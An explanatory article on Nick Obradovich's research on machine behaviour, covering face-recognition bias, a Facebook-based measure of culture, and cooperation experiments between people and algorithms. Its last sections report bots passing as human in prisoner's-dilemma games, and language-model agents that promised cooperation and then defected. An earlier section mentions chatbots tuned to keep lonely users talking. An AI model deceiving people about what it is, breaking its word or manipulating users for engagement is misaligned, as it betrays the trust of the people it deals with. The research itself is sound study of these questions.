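# Nick Obradovich and the Center for Humans and Machines: research on the social effects of AI

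## Who Nick Obradovich is and what machine behaviour means

Nick Obradovich is a computational social scientist, who studies human behaviour with large digital data sets and computation. He earned his first degree, in economics and environmental studies, in 2009, according to Santa Clara University's *ESS Alumnus Nick Obradovich*. The MIT Media Lab's profile, *Nick Obradovich*, lists a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, a postdoctoral post at Harvard and some years as a research scientist in MIT's Scalable Cooperation group. He then became senior research scientist and principal investigator at the Center for Humans and Machines (the Center), which the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan founded at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Social, natural and computer scientists work together there on the problems that AI poses for people. Obradovich works on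 AI and on a measure of culture drawn from Facebook's advertising data. He also studies how a warming climate affects sleep, mood, mental health and civil conflict.

The Max Planck Society's undated *Researcher Portfolio* places him at the Center. He had evidently left by the end of 2022, since two papers he wrote with Tim Johnson in December 2022 and January 2023 give Project Regeneration as his affiliation. By 2024 he was publishing from the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, Oklahoma. His present post is unclear. In November 2026, the menu of investigators on the institute's *Funding Sources* page did not include him.

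### The case for a science of machine behaviour

Machine behaviour is the empirical study of what AI systems do, with the methods scientists use to study animals and people. The paper *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian et al., 2019), published in *Nature* that April, set out the programme for this field. It has 23 authors, and the first three, Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and Obradovich, contributed equally. All three were then at the MIT Media Lab, though Rahwan already listed the Center as a second affiliation. Their co-authors include biologists who study animal groups, an anthropologist, economists, and researchers at Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The paper is a review and reports no new experiments.

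The paper's central term, "AI agent", covers any algorithm that makes decisions, simple or complex, so it includes credit-scoring formulas as well as robots. Calling an algorithm an agent does not imply that it has intentions or bears blame. The authors compare machines to a dog that bites a passer-by. The owner is responsible for the bite, but it is still useful to study how dogs behave.

Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons for the new field. First, algorithms are widely used to rank news, set prices, trade shares, score loan applicants and inform prison sentences. Second, they are opaque. A few lines of code can train a model whose workings its own developers cannot follow, and companies keep most of the important code and data secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs. Third, even a researcher with full access to the code may not be able to predict what the system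 will do once it is in use and interacting with other algorithms.

The third reason is that machines' effects on people are hard to foresee. A device that nudges children towards better study habits could also nudge them towards a brand of toy. Scale adds to the difficulty, because political misinformation may do little harm if it reaches a handful of people but a lot if it spreads through a social network.

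### Tinbergen's four questions

The authors organise the field using a scheme from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of any behaviour has four compatible parts: its mechanism, development, function and evolution. A bird sings because of its nerves and muscles, because it learned the song when young, because song helps it to breed, and because its ancestors sang.

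The paper's examples of driverless cars let readers ask all four questions about a single program, which decides when such a car overtakes a slower vehicle.

A behaviour's mechanism is whatever triggers and produces it at the time. In the car, this includes the driving policy, which turns sensor readings into a manoeuvre, as well as the resolution of the cameras, the accuracy of the object detector and the response of the steering. Two cars with the same policy but different cameras might well overtake differently.

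Development is how this machine came to behave as it does. Engineers wrote the policy, chose its training examples, replaced hardware and sent out upgrades after the sale. Some systems also change through their own experience. A researcher could study development by comparing successive versions of the software, or by retraining it on different data.

The function of a behaviour is what it does for the people and institutions with a stake in it, and so why it persists. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that, without regulation, cars that fail to put their own passengers first may sell badly. If so, buyers' preferences would partly explain why a car overtakes aggressively, and inspecting its code would not reveal this.

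Evolution concerns a behaviour's longer history. Carmakers reuse old code and may share object-detection libraries and training data, so a quirk in how a car overtakes could come from a design that suited an earlier task. "Machine behaviour" acknowledges that the analogy with biology is loosest here. Animals mostly inherit traits once, from two parents, whereas a change to one car's software can reach millions of others overnight. A patent or a privacy law can also stop a trait from spreading.

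Computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development by 2019. Function and evolution had received less attention, and economists and biologists are more obviously trained to study them.

### From single machines to mixed groups

Researchers can ask each question at three scales, the smallest of which is the single machine. At this scale, they can compare a machine's behaviour under different conditions, for example by testing how a program that predicts reoffending behaves when given data unlike its training data. They can also compare several machines under the same conditions, for example by placing identical advertisements on rival platforms. Obradovich's later trust and altruism games with a large language model, an AI system trained to continue text, belong at this scale.

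The next scale is groups of machines, which may behave together in ways that can't be seen in any single machine. Bots that edit Wikipedia interact with one another, and trading programs have together produced flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in market prices that no designer intended.

The largest scale is the hybrid human–machine system, in which people and algorithms affect each other. People choose the training data, the machine's output changes what people do, and records of that behaviour become new training data. Rahwan and colleagues call for long-term studies of these loops outside the laboratory. The evidence they could cite in 2019 came mainly from short laboratory studies, including one in which simple bots helped groups of people coordinate. The Center's experiments on people interacting with machines continue this line of research.

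### Barriers, and a marketplace for testing

Secrecy and complexity make such research technically difficult. It also carries legal risks, because outsiders probing a platform may need to create fake personas or hide their identity, which can breach the terms of service. When the paper appeared, it was uncertain whether a breach exposed researchers to civil or criminal penalties, for instance under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company may also sue if the research damages its reputation. Experiments on live systems can harm ordinary users, so they need ethical oversight.

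The way institutions train researchers adds another difficulty. The engineers who build AI systems rarely study experimental design or causal inference, and behavioural scientists can seldom judge whether an AI technique suits its task. A year earlier, Obradovich and his MIT colleagues had tried to measure the resulting lag in research. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne et al., 2018) argued that new AI systems appear faster than studies of their behaviour. Ziv Epstein and Blakeley Payne led the work, and Obradovich is seventh of its nine authors.

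They searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference between 1987 and 2017. They counted a paper as introducing a new model if its abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce". They counted it as a study of existing models if the abstract contained a phrase such as "we examine" or "we compare" but none of the first four terms. The number of papers introducing new models grew much faster than the number studying existing ones.

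This is weak evidence for the size of the gap. Authors call almost everything novel, including proofs and data sets. The rule also counts any paper that both proposes a method and studies older ones as "new", which automatically widens the gap. NIPS is a conference for people who build models, so social scientists who audit algorithms would mostly publish elsewhere. The same paper cites a better-grounded figure from the journalist Matthew Hutson, who reported that only 6% of 400 authors at two leading AI conferences had shared their code.

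To remedy this, Epstein and colleagues proposed TuringBox, an online marketplace with two kinds of user. Contributors would upload algorithms, or scripts that query a company's system over the internet. Examiners would test these, and many examiners would be social scientists who lacked the skill to install such systems themselves. Nobody would pay, but contributors would get automatic comparisons with rival algorithms, and both groups would build reputations.

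*TuringBox* (Epstein, Payne, Shen and colleagues, 2018), which lists Obradovich eighth of ten authors, describes a version of the platform demonstrated at an AI conference that July. A contributor uploaded a Python or JavaScript file, and the platform tested it on dummy data to check that it ran. An examiner then picked algorithms and a data set from a menu, and the server ran them in a sealed environment and returned the results. In one demonstration, users looked for differences in how commercial image-recognition services treated people of different body types. In the other, they swapped single words across a large body of text, such as "white" for "black", and measured how much this changed the score from a program that rates text as positive or negative.

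The project does not seem to have got much further. An undated FAQ on the TuringBox website describes the site as not yet functional and a full version as coming soon. The design also had weak incentives, since a university group might upload its code for the sake of reputation, but a company with a secret and possibly embarrassing system had little to gain. For those company systems, TuringBox would have depended on outside access, which carries legal risks.

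### An example: unequal errors in face recognition

*SensitiveLoss* (2020), a study from Obradovich's time at the Center, is an example of research on single machines. The researchers measured how often face-recognition models fail for different groups of people and then tried to even out the failures. Ignacio Serna, Aythami Morales and Julian Fierrez of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid wrote it with Cebrian, Obradovich and Rahwan of Max Planck. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version in 2022.

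A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The system treats two photographs as showing the same person if their points are closer together than a set threshold. It can wrongly match two strangers or fail to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold produces more false matches and fewer missed ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent, and lower is better.

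The authors suspected the training data. Across the popular face databases they examined, people labelled as Asian made up about 9% of the content, compared with more than 35% of the world's population. A classifier assigned these labels, so the database shares are estimates. The authors then tested three existing models on DiveFace, a database with equal numbers of people in six groups. The error rate for the worst-served group was higher than that for white men by 94% with VGG-Face, 124% with ResNet-50 and 150% with ArcFace. In the preprint's conclusion, the authors report gaps of up to 200%, but their results do not support that figure.

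Most of the problem was in comparing photographs of different people, whom the models told apart less well in some groups than in others. Distances between two photographs of the same person looked similar in every group, but distances between photographs of different people varied by group.

The remedy changes the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. It works on triplets of photographs: an anchor A, a second picture P of the same person, and a picture N of somebody else. Writing d for the distance between two points, the loss for one triplet is

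d(A, P)² − d(A, N)² + Δ

where Δ is a safety margin. (The preprint prints the two distances in the opposite order, but its explanation and diagram require this one.) Making the loss small pulls the two pictures of one person together and pushes the stranger away. Suppose that Δ is 0.2, the squared distance to P is 0.5 and the squared distance to N is 0.6. The stranger is farther off, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 and training continues to separate them. Once the stranger reaches 0.8 the gap exceeds the margin and the triplet drops out.

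Triplet losses were already standard, but Serna and colleagues added a way of choosing the triplets. Each training batch holds three photographs each of 300 people, with equal numbers of people from every group. In the "restricted" variant, the stranger must come from the same group as the anchor, so the model has to learn to tell one Asian woman from another, which is harder than telling her from a white man. The "unrestricted" variant also allows triplets that mix groups. In both variants, the program keeps only triplets in which the stranger is farther from the anchor than the match is, but still inside the margin. A group that the model handles badly tends to supply more of these triplets and so gets more training. The method leaves the original network unchanged and trains one extra layer on top of it.

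The table gives equal error rates on DiveFace, in per cent, before and after the unrestricted variant, under the database's own group labels.

| Group | VGG-Face | ResNet-50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 1.62 → 1.84 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.71 |
| Caucasian women | 1.76 → 1.98 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| African/Indian men | 2.06 → 1.63 | 0.88 → 0.74 | 1.11 → 1.08 |
| African/Indian women | 2.33 → 1.77 | 1.41 → 1.21 | 1.98 → 1.79 |
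| Asian men | 2.53 → 1.38 | 0.99 → 0.58 | 1.34 → 1.24 |
| Asian women | 3.15 → 1.44 | 1.26 → 0.60 | 1.27 → 1.17 |
| Average | 2.24 → 1.67 | 0.98 → 0.81 | 1.22 → 1.11 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.51 → 0.21 | 0.28 → 0.21 | 0.39 → 0.37 |

With VGG-Face the method worked as intended, although errors rose slightly for white men and women. ArcFace, the most heavily optimised of the three, changed little. Its error rate for the worst group was 2.5 times that for the best group before the treatment and about 2.7 times afterwards, although the standard deviation fell slightly. On two other databases, which divide people by ethnicity alone, the method reduced errors for every group. All these tests used new people from the same databases that supplied the extra training, so they do not show how well the layer would work on pictures from other sources, such as a border camera.

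The broadest figures Serna and colleagues cite for commercial products come from a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. At settings that produced one false match in a thousand for white men, all but two of 167 algorithms were more than twice as likely to misidentify black women, and some were 40 times as likely. These figures may not hold for products on sale in 2026.

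### Is the field new?

A sceptic could say that machine behaviour is a new name for old work. Cyberneticists studied animals and machines as systems governed by feedback in the 1940s, and researchers in human–computer interaction have run controlled experiments on people and software for decades.

*Machine behaviour* distinguishes the field from engineering by its aims and methods. Rahwan and colleagues describe engineers as measuring a system to improve its benchmark score. Researchers in machine behaviour would instead study what the system does, including things nobody designed it to do, using randomised experiments, causal inference from observational data and descriptive statistics about whole populations of machines. Rahwan and colleagues concede that the field overlaps with computer science and robotics, and they include human–computer interaction among the disciplines already warning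 about unintended effects.

That separates the field fairly well from benchmark-driven engineering, but much less well from human–computer interaction, which often uses the same methods. The authors do not compare it with cybernetics. Many of the studies they cite were finished before the field had a name, which also suggests that it is less distinct. *SensitiveLoss* lists "machine behavior" among its index terms, yet half of it is an engineering paper about lowering an error rate. The framework has a stronger claim to novelty because it applies the same four questions to a biased face-recognition model, a flash crash and a dating algorithm, and includes biologists and economists in the work of answering them. Whether that amounts to a discipline or a useful way of sorting research is partly a matter of taste.

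### His stated views on AI

Obradovich's views on AI appear mostly in co-authored papers, so it is hard to say what he alone thinks. Very little is on record about his views on extreme risks. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* suggests in one sentence that a controlled place to examine "emergent superintelligences" could help curb their adverse effects, and the 2019 paper mentions a fear of losing human oversight of machines. Neither paper gives his own estimate of the danger.

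He is the first of seven authors on a review of language models in mental health care, which raises more specific concerns. Obradovich, Khalsa and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in psychiatry*, see uses for the technology such as summarising therapy sessions, helping with diagnosis and delivering exercises from established therapies. The evidence they cite for chatbot therapy is thin. In a pilot study of a voice-based coach called LUMEN, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell modestly compared with a waiting-list group, but the sample was small and the participants had only mild to moderate symptoms. One of the review's authors and his colleagues later built a version of LUMEN with ChatGPT-4 in under an hour. The review lists that speed as an advantage and the lack of control over such a chatbot's replies as a major drawback.

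Two of the risks they describe extend beyond clinical care. If language models replace workers quickly and in large numbers, mental health could decline as it has in past recessions. A chatbot that is always pleasant and remembers the details of a user's life may also draw lonely people away from human company, especially if its maker tunes it to keep them talking. The authors treat the second risk as an open empirical question, since the same tools might also help people find company.

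They end by calling for guardrails, including ethical guidelines, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system fail before the public uses it), and safety checks that involve patients, clinicians, industry and government. They also want monitoring to continue after release, which they say existing guidelines often leave out. They describe effective regulation as "an aspiration rather than a reality". A later systematic review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, still lists invented content and unsafe replies among the dangers to patients.

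## Measuring culture with Facebook's advertising data

Facebook's advertising system includes a program that infers which topics interest each user. The program is an AI agent in the broad sense used in the study of machine behaviour. In *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* (2022), Obradovich, Özak and eight colleagues used the program's output to estimate the cultural distance between populations, a measure of how far two groups differ in their values, interests or habits.

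Obradovich is the first author, and his coauthors include Rahwan, Cebrian, several economists and a group of engineers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Rahwan, Cebrian and two of the engineers had already used Facebook's advertising data in a 2018 study of gender inequality. Rahwan's project page, *measuring Culture*, lists that study beside the culture paper. The team collected the data for the culture paper in 2017 and 2018, before Obradovich moved to the Center. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2020) circulated a working paper with the same title, which contains much of the technical detail.

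### The trouble with surveys

Social scientists often compare cultures using surveys such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Surveys can cover many countries but have room for few questions, and Obradovich and colleagues object that researchers' choice of questions depends on their own culture. One researcher may leave out television as trivial, while another may think viewing hours reveal what people value. People may also give the respectable answer when a stranger asks about adultery. Ethnographers get a fuller picture by living among a group for a long time, but nobody could do that in every region of the world.

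The authors define culture as whatever people pass on socially rather than genetically. Under this very broad definition, a taste for the game Angry Birds counts just as a religious faith does. The definition suits Facebook's data, which has categories for both. Readers who think some parts of culture matter more than others will find the measure harder to accept.

### From clicks to a distance

Facebook infers users' interests from what they declare, which pages they like, which advertisements they click, which apps they install, where they go and what they do on other websites that use its advertising. An advertiser can specify an audience, such as people in Bavaria who are interested in surfing. Facebook's Marketing API, which lets outside software query the system, estimates how many users fit. These estimates are called advertising audience data. The "two billion humans" are the users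 counted in these estimates, and the researchers saw only the counts.

To build a list of interests, the team ran every article title in the English Wikipedia and every entry in an English dictionary through the interface's search function. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 399,182 interests. They kept the 59,763 with a potential audience of at least 500,000 people worldwide. They then sent more than 75 million queries, covering 225 countries and territories, 413 regions within countries and 58 Californian counties. Each interest has its own identifier, so "football" refers to the same category whatever language the user speaks.

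For each population, the researchers divided the number of users with a given interest by the total number of users. Repeating this for every interest gives a long list of shares, or vector. To compare two populations, A and B, they calculated the cosine distance between the vectors:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of the two populations' shares for each interest. ‖A‖, the length of A's vector, is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Because shares are never negative, the distance runs from 0, when two populations have the same interests in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no interests in common.

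Suppose there are only three interests. In country A, 30% of users are interested in football, 10% in yoga and 5% in surfing. In country B, the figures are 20%, 15% and 5%. The top of the fraction is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0775. The two lengths are about 0.320 and 0.255, which multiply to about 0.0816. The similarity is therefore about 0.949 and the distance about 0.051.

The authors do not rescale the shares first, because the formula already ignores the length of each vector. If Facebook detected only half as many interests in country B, so that its shares fell to 10%, 7.5% and 2.5%, the distance would still be 0.051. This matters for countries such as Spain and Italy, which are similar in size, wealth and Facebook use but have vectors of very different lengths, perhaps because Facebook identifies interests more easily in one country than in the other.

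The formula also gives popular interests much more weight than rare ones. Suppose a fourth interest attracts 0.1% of users in A and 1% in B. This tenfold difference would raise the distance only from 0.0505 to 0.0511. So although the measure includes nearly 60,000 interests, the most popular ones account for much of the distance.

### Comparison with older measures

To check the measure, Obradovich and colleagues compared it with distances calculated from the World Values Survey. Across 69 countries (2,346 pairs), the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.54. The pairs are not independent, since each country appears in 68 of them, so they used a Mantel test, which shuffles the country labels to see how often chance alone would produce a correlation this strong. The p-value was 0.0001.

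A correlation of 0.54 means that the two measures share about 29% of their variation. The Facebook measure correlated less strongly with linguistic, geographical, religious and genetic distance. In the working paper, its correlation with the survey was still slightly above 0.35 after the authors controlled for those four, so it reflects more than geographical distance. Some of the mismatch may come from timing, since the survey answers date from 1981 to 2010.

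The researchers suggest that the rest of the mismatch reflects parts of culture that the survey misses. To support this, they used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping variables with fewer combined ones, starting with the combination that explains the most variation. It took 29 components to account for 80% of the variation between countries in the Facebook data, and 11 in the survey.

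Random error could produce the same result, because errors in thousands of separate audience estimates would be largely uncorrelated and would also require many components. The number of components also depends partly on the number of variables, and the survey supplied only 98 questions. The authors call the result suggestive, which seems right. Repeating the analysis on data from another year would help, because only real cultural differences should reappear.

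The team also tested whether Facebook interests could predict close to 50 traits that other researchers had measured. They trained a machine-learning program on 90% of the countries, used it to predict each trait in the remaining 10%, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The correlation between predicted and observed values averaged about 0.6, but the working paper shows large differences between traits.

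| Trait | Correlation, predicted and observed | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility rate | 0.85 | 156 |
| Pork consumption | 0.84 | 138 |
| Healthy life expectancy | 0.83 | 123 |
| Individualism | 0.82 | 69 |
| Patience | 0.63 | 72 |
| Trust | 0.41 | 72 |
| Positive reciprocity (returning favours) | 0.08 | 72 |
| Negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness) | 0.04 | 72 |
| Altruism | −0.15 | 72 |

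The program was good at predicting traits that tend to vary with a country's wealth or religion. It was bad at predicting altruism and reciprocity, which are closer to what psychologists and economists usually mean by values. The random splits also made the task easier, since a program trained on Denmark and Sweden could make a good guess about Norway. The average of 0.6 is therefore an optimistic measure of how well the data capture values.

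The authors also grouped countries with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. It placed the United States beside Canada, Germany beside Austria, Brazil near Portugal, and Puerto Rico closer to Latin America than to the United States. These groupings are reassuring, though almost any cluster is easy to explain after the fact. Among the countries that the survey also covers, Japan's position looked odd, which the authors attribute to the algorithm's difficulty with outliers.

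### Borders, regions and gender

Almost every European region was culturally closer to the other regions of its own country than to any region abroad. Catalonia, for example, was closer to every other Spanish region than to France or Italy, and Paris had more in common with the French countryside than with Madrid. The only exceptions were Flanders in Belgium and County Donegal in Ireland. The authors trace both to fairly recent border changes. Belgium and the Netherlands split the province of Limburg in the 1830s, and Ireland was partitioned in the 1920s.

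Language offers a simpler explanation for Flanders, whose closest foreign region was Dutch Limburg. Flemings speak Dutch, while most people in Brussels and Wallonia speak French. Language cannot explain the whole pattern, since most Irish regions were closer to one another than to anywhere in Britain. People in the same country also share television channels, political parties, shops and football leagues, all of which appear among Facebook's interests. The result shows that countries differ in what their people follow online, but not how far deeper values change at a border.

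Within countries, the researchers linked regions by similarity and used an algorithm to find groups with strong internal links. In Germany it found two groups, which closely matched the old division between East and West. This test covered 13 German regions and excluded the city-states of Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen. India's 34 regions formed three groups that roughly followed its language families. In the United States, the Midwestern states clustered together, as did the Southern ones, while Alaska's results were close to those of North Dakota, Idaho and New Hampshire. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers took Alaska's position as support for the idea that the physical environment shapes culture, a claim that does not appear in the journal version.

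The paper also calculates how divided each country is by region, using the average cultural distance between its regions, weighted by population. Among 18 countries, Britain was the least divided and India the most. Rich countries were generally less divided than poorer ones, although Thailand was less divided than the United States, and Spain was more divided than Brazil.

Countries with larger regional divisions had smaller differences between men and women, with a correlation of −0.702. The caption to the relevant chart describes the gender measure as cosine similarity, on which a high score would mean that men and women were alike, but this is evidently a mistake. The methods section and the chart's axis both treat the measure as a distance, so a high score means a large difference. The scores also run from about 0.10 to 0.18, and as similarities these would mean that men and women in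 every country had almost nothing in common.

Eighteen countries is a small sample, and the authors picked them by hand to get a mix of rich and poor, large and small. The number of regions per country ranges from 3 to 76, and splitting a country into more regions can change how divided it looks. Where few women use Facebook, those who do may be unusually similar to the men who do, which would make the gender gap look smaller than it is. A separate comparison of 40 countries found only a weak link between divisions by age and by gender (0.234), which could easily have arisen by chance.

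### Whose interests, and who decides

Obradovich and colleagues accept that their results apply only to Facebook users, not to whole populations. They repeated the main comparisons without countries that had fewer than 300,000 people or where under 5% of the population used Facebook, and the results barely changed. Results were also similar when they split the countries by how closely the users' age and sex matched the population's. These checks show that the match with the World Values Survey does not depend on a few unusual countries, but people who stay off Facebook may still have different interests from those who use it.

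Other results depend more on the sample. The authors looked for the world's "cultural centre", the country with the smallest average distance from the world's population. It was South Africa when they included all 225 countries and territories, and India when they left out small countries and those with little Facebook use. When they weighted the countries in that smaller sample by Facebook users instead of population, it was Switzerland. China came third in the population-weighted ranking of all 225, although in the working paper the authors call Facebook's figures for China unrealistic and say they excluded them from the analysis.

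The choice of interests introduces its own bias. The researchers wanted to avoid having scholars decide what counts as culture, but their method leaves that decision to Facebook, which picks categories that help to sell advertising. They acknowledge this, and note that Facebook offers no categories for topics it bans, such as sex and hate speech. Their own search adds to the bias, because English Wikipedia covers English-speaking countries most thoroughly and the cut-off of 500,000 users removes anything popular only in a small country, such as a singer followed by everyone in Iceland but few people elsewhere.

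Facebook's guesses about individuals are often wrong. When Pew Research Center (2019) asked American users to look at the interests Facebook had assigned to them, 59% said the categories reflected their real interests, while 27% called them not very or not at all accurate. Averaging across millions of people should largely remove random mistakes, but not systematic ones.

The working paper lists interests at least twice as common in one American state as in any other. Many make sense, such as the Book of Mormon in Utah and Cajun cuisine in Louisiana, but some seem to come from confused names. Kentucky's list includes *Felis silvestris*, the wildcat, presumably because the University of Kentucky's sports teams are called the Wildcats, and Kansas's list includes the rock band Kansas. If the program confuses names in this way, some of the distance between two places will reflect the confusion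 rather than differences in what people like.

The authors do not present the measure as a replacement for surveys or fieldwork. They point out that heavy traffic to religious websites does not show how much religion matters to the people who visit them. They also concede that even a large difference between two regions can be hard to explain in ordinary terms when it is spread over thousands of interests.

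### Privacy

Obradovich and colleagues say that their data "do not present privacy concerns", because they describe groups and cannot identify any individual. This is reasonable for the data set itself, since nobody could recover one person's profile from the share of Spaniards who like surfing. But two of the paper's authors had helped to show that the advertising system that supplied the data does raise privacy concerns.

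Ángel and Rubén Cuevas co-wrote *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether an advertiser could single out one person using only that person's interests. The team ran 21 advertising campaigns aimed at three of its own members. They concluded that an advertiser who knows enough of a person's interests can systematically use the platform to show an advertisement to that person alone. They call this nanotargeting and warn that it could be used for manipulation or blackmail. In a statement from his university, UC3M, Ángel Cuevas called on platforms to ensure that every advertisement can reach a minimum number of people, such as 1,000.

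For privacy reasons, Facebook already reported any monthly audience smaller than 1,000 as 1,000. The culture project needed accurate counts for rare interests in small places, so whenever a monthly figure hit this minimum, the researchers used the daily figure instead. This probably put nobody at risk, but it bypassed a privacy safeguard and mixed monthly and daily counts in the same vector.

Consent is also an issue, because people can object to such profiling even if no researcher learns their names. In the Pew Research Center survey, 74% of American users had not known that Facebook kept a list of their interests, and 51% were uncomfortable with it once they saw it.

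### Access and later uses

The paper describes its method as one that other researchers could use freely, through public data. By the time the journal published it in May 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had already begun to reduce the options available to advertisers. Meta announced in November 2021 that from 19 January 2022 it would remove targeting options on sensitive topics, including health, race, political affiliation, religion and sexual orientation. The original list of interests had included Sunni Islam, Orthodox Judaism and left-wing politics. A new round of data collection would therefore probably lack many of the interests closest to the topics the World Values Survey covers, and its distances would not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

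It is unclear whether Meta's interface would still allow data collection on the original scale in 2026. Checking the published results is easier because the researchers arranged to share their data and code in public repositories. The measure is a poor tool for tracking cultural change because Meta can change its categories, or how it assigns them, at any time. A shift in the numbers could therefore come from the users or from the software.

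Researchers have continued to use Facebook interests. The economics index IDEAS lists eight later studies that cite the working paper by Obradovich and colleagues. Three of them, none co-written by Obradovich, mention Facebook interests in their titles. Eric Hanushek and three colleagues used the interests to study patience and regional differences in human capital in a 2026 paper in *The Economic Journal*. Patience was a sensible choice because Facebook interests had predicted it better than the other five economic preferences in the original test. Ettore Recchi, Lorenzo Gabrielli and Daniela Ghio applied the approach to the Italian diaspora in 2025. The same year, four of the original authors published a study of how men's and women's preferences differ across 45,397 interests.

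## Experiments on how machines change human cooperation, honesty and judgement

The Facebook project used records of people who did not know they were part of a study. In the experiments below, people play against an algorithm, judge its output or give it instructions, so each experiment is a small hybrid human–machine system. Rahwan is an author of all four main studies, and Obradovich is an author of the one on manipulated images.

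### An algorithm that sends messages

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a repeated game, the same two players play several rounds, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

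Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with people in such games. Rahwan, then at MIT, and Cebrian were among the nine authors. The team first tested 25 existing algorithms against one another in games with two players and two choices. One of them, S++, came first or second on all six measures, but it did much worse with people. Across four games, S++ and a human partner cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people also struggled to cooperate.

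S++ has a menu of strategies, which the authors call experts. Some aim for a particular division of the points and punish a partner who departs from it, some do the same without punishing, and one learns from the partner's moves. The program estimates the most that each expert could earn and compares this with its aspiration level, a running estimate of the payoff it can achieve. It discards the experts that fall short, picks one of the rest and follows it for m rounds. Then it updates the aspiration level:

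new level = λᵐ × old level + (1 − λᵐ) × R

R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes. Suppose the old level is 3, λᵐ is 0.8 and the program has averaged 1 point a round. The new level is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and the program can now choose some experts that it previously ruled out.

The researchers then built a new version, S#, that could exchange messages with its partner. Before each round, both players could send phrases from a fixed list of 19 types, including proposals, threats and praise. Each expert had its own script, so the messages matched what the program was about to do. S# also favoured experts that fitted its partner's latest proposal.

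In three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three different games without knowing whether their partner was a person. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the program S#. The program sent more threats and hostile messages and less praise than people did, but participants took it for a human about as often as they did a real person.

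Two copies of the program S# cooperated more reliably than two people. Many participants defected after cooperation was under way, which nearly always lost them points, and many broke promises. S# seldom did either. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people who avoided both would have done nearly as well as S#.

The fixed phrases suited S#, because players could send only messages it could interpret. The final study was also small, with 36 pairings of each kind involving people. Because the computer hid each partner's identity, the results could not show how people would treat a partner they knew to be a machine.

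### The cost of disclosure

Ishowo-Oloko, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues examined that question in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Obradovich was not an author, but Rahwan and Bonnefon listed the Center among their affiliations. The team recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with another person or with S++, the version that sends no messages. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

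Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, whichever kind of partner they believed they had. The gap emerged over time, as cooperation between people declined while cooperation with bots held steady. But participants cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot. This difference was clear by the second round, even when the partner had made the same first move. Disclosing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage over a human partner.

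The algorithm may have made the loss worse. When S++ earns less, its aspiration level falls, and it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The level fell further when participants knew that they faced a bot, so a modest initial prejudice could have reinforced itself. The researchers told another 190 participants that people tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not been told.

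Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think society would have to decide by a general policy whether bots may pass as human, because a bot cannot ask someone's permission to do so without giving itself away. They do not conclude that bots should. They compare a policy of hiding bots' identity to orchestras' blind auditions, but concede that bots raise a harder ethical problem. Blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as better, whereas deceiving people about a machine may conflict with respect for them.

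### Playing against language models

Language models can converse freely, which S# could not. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma and talked with their partners before each choice. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and in the main experiment they knew whether their partners were people or machines. The researchers gave the language model one of three characters. The selfish agent pursued its own payoff, the cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and the fair agent considered both interests but gave slightly more weight to its own.

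People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, less with cooperative agents, and least with selfish ones. Those who met cooperative agents were split on whether other participants would return the cooperation or exploit it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a similar imbalance, in which people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

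Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Across the three characters, participants cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. This correlation does not show that breaking promises helps, because the fair agents differed from the others in many other ways. Some of the penalty remained, since participants broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people.

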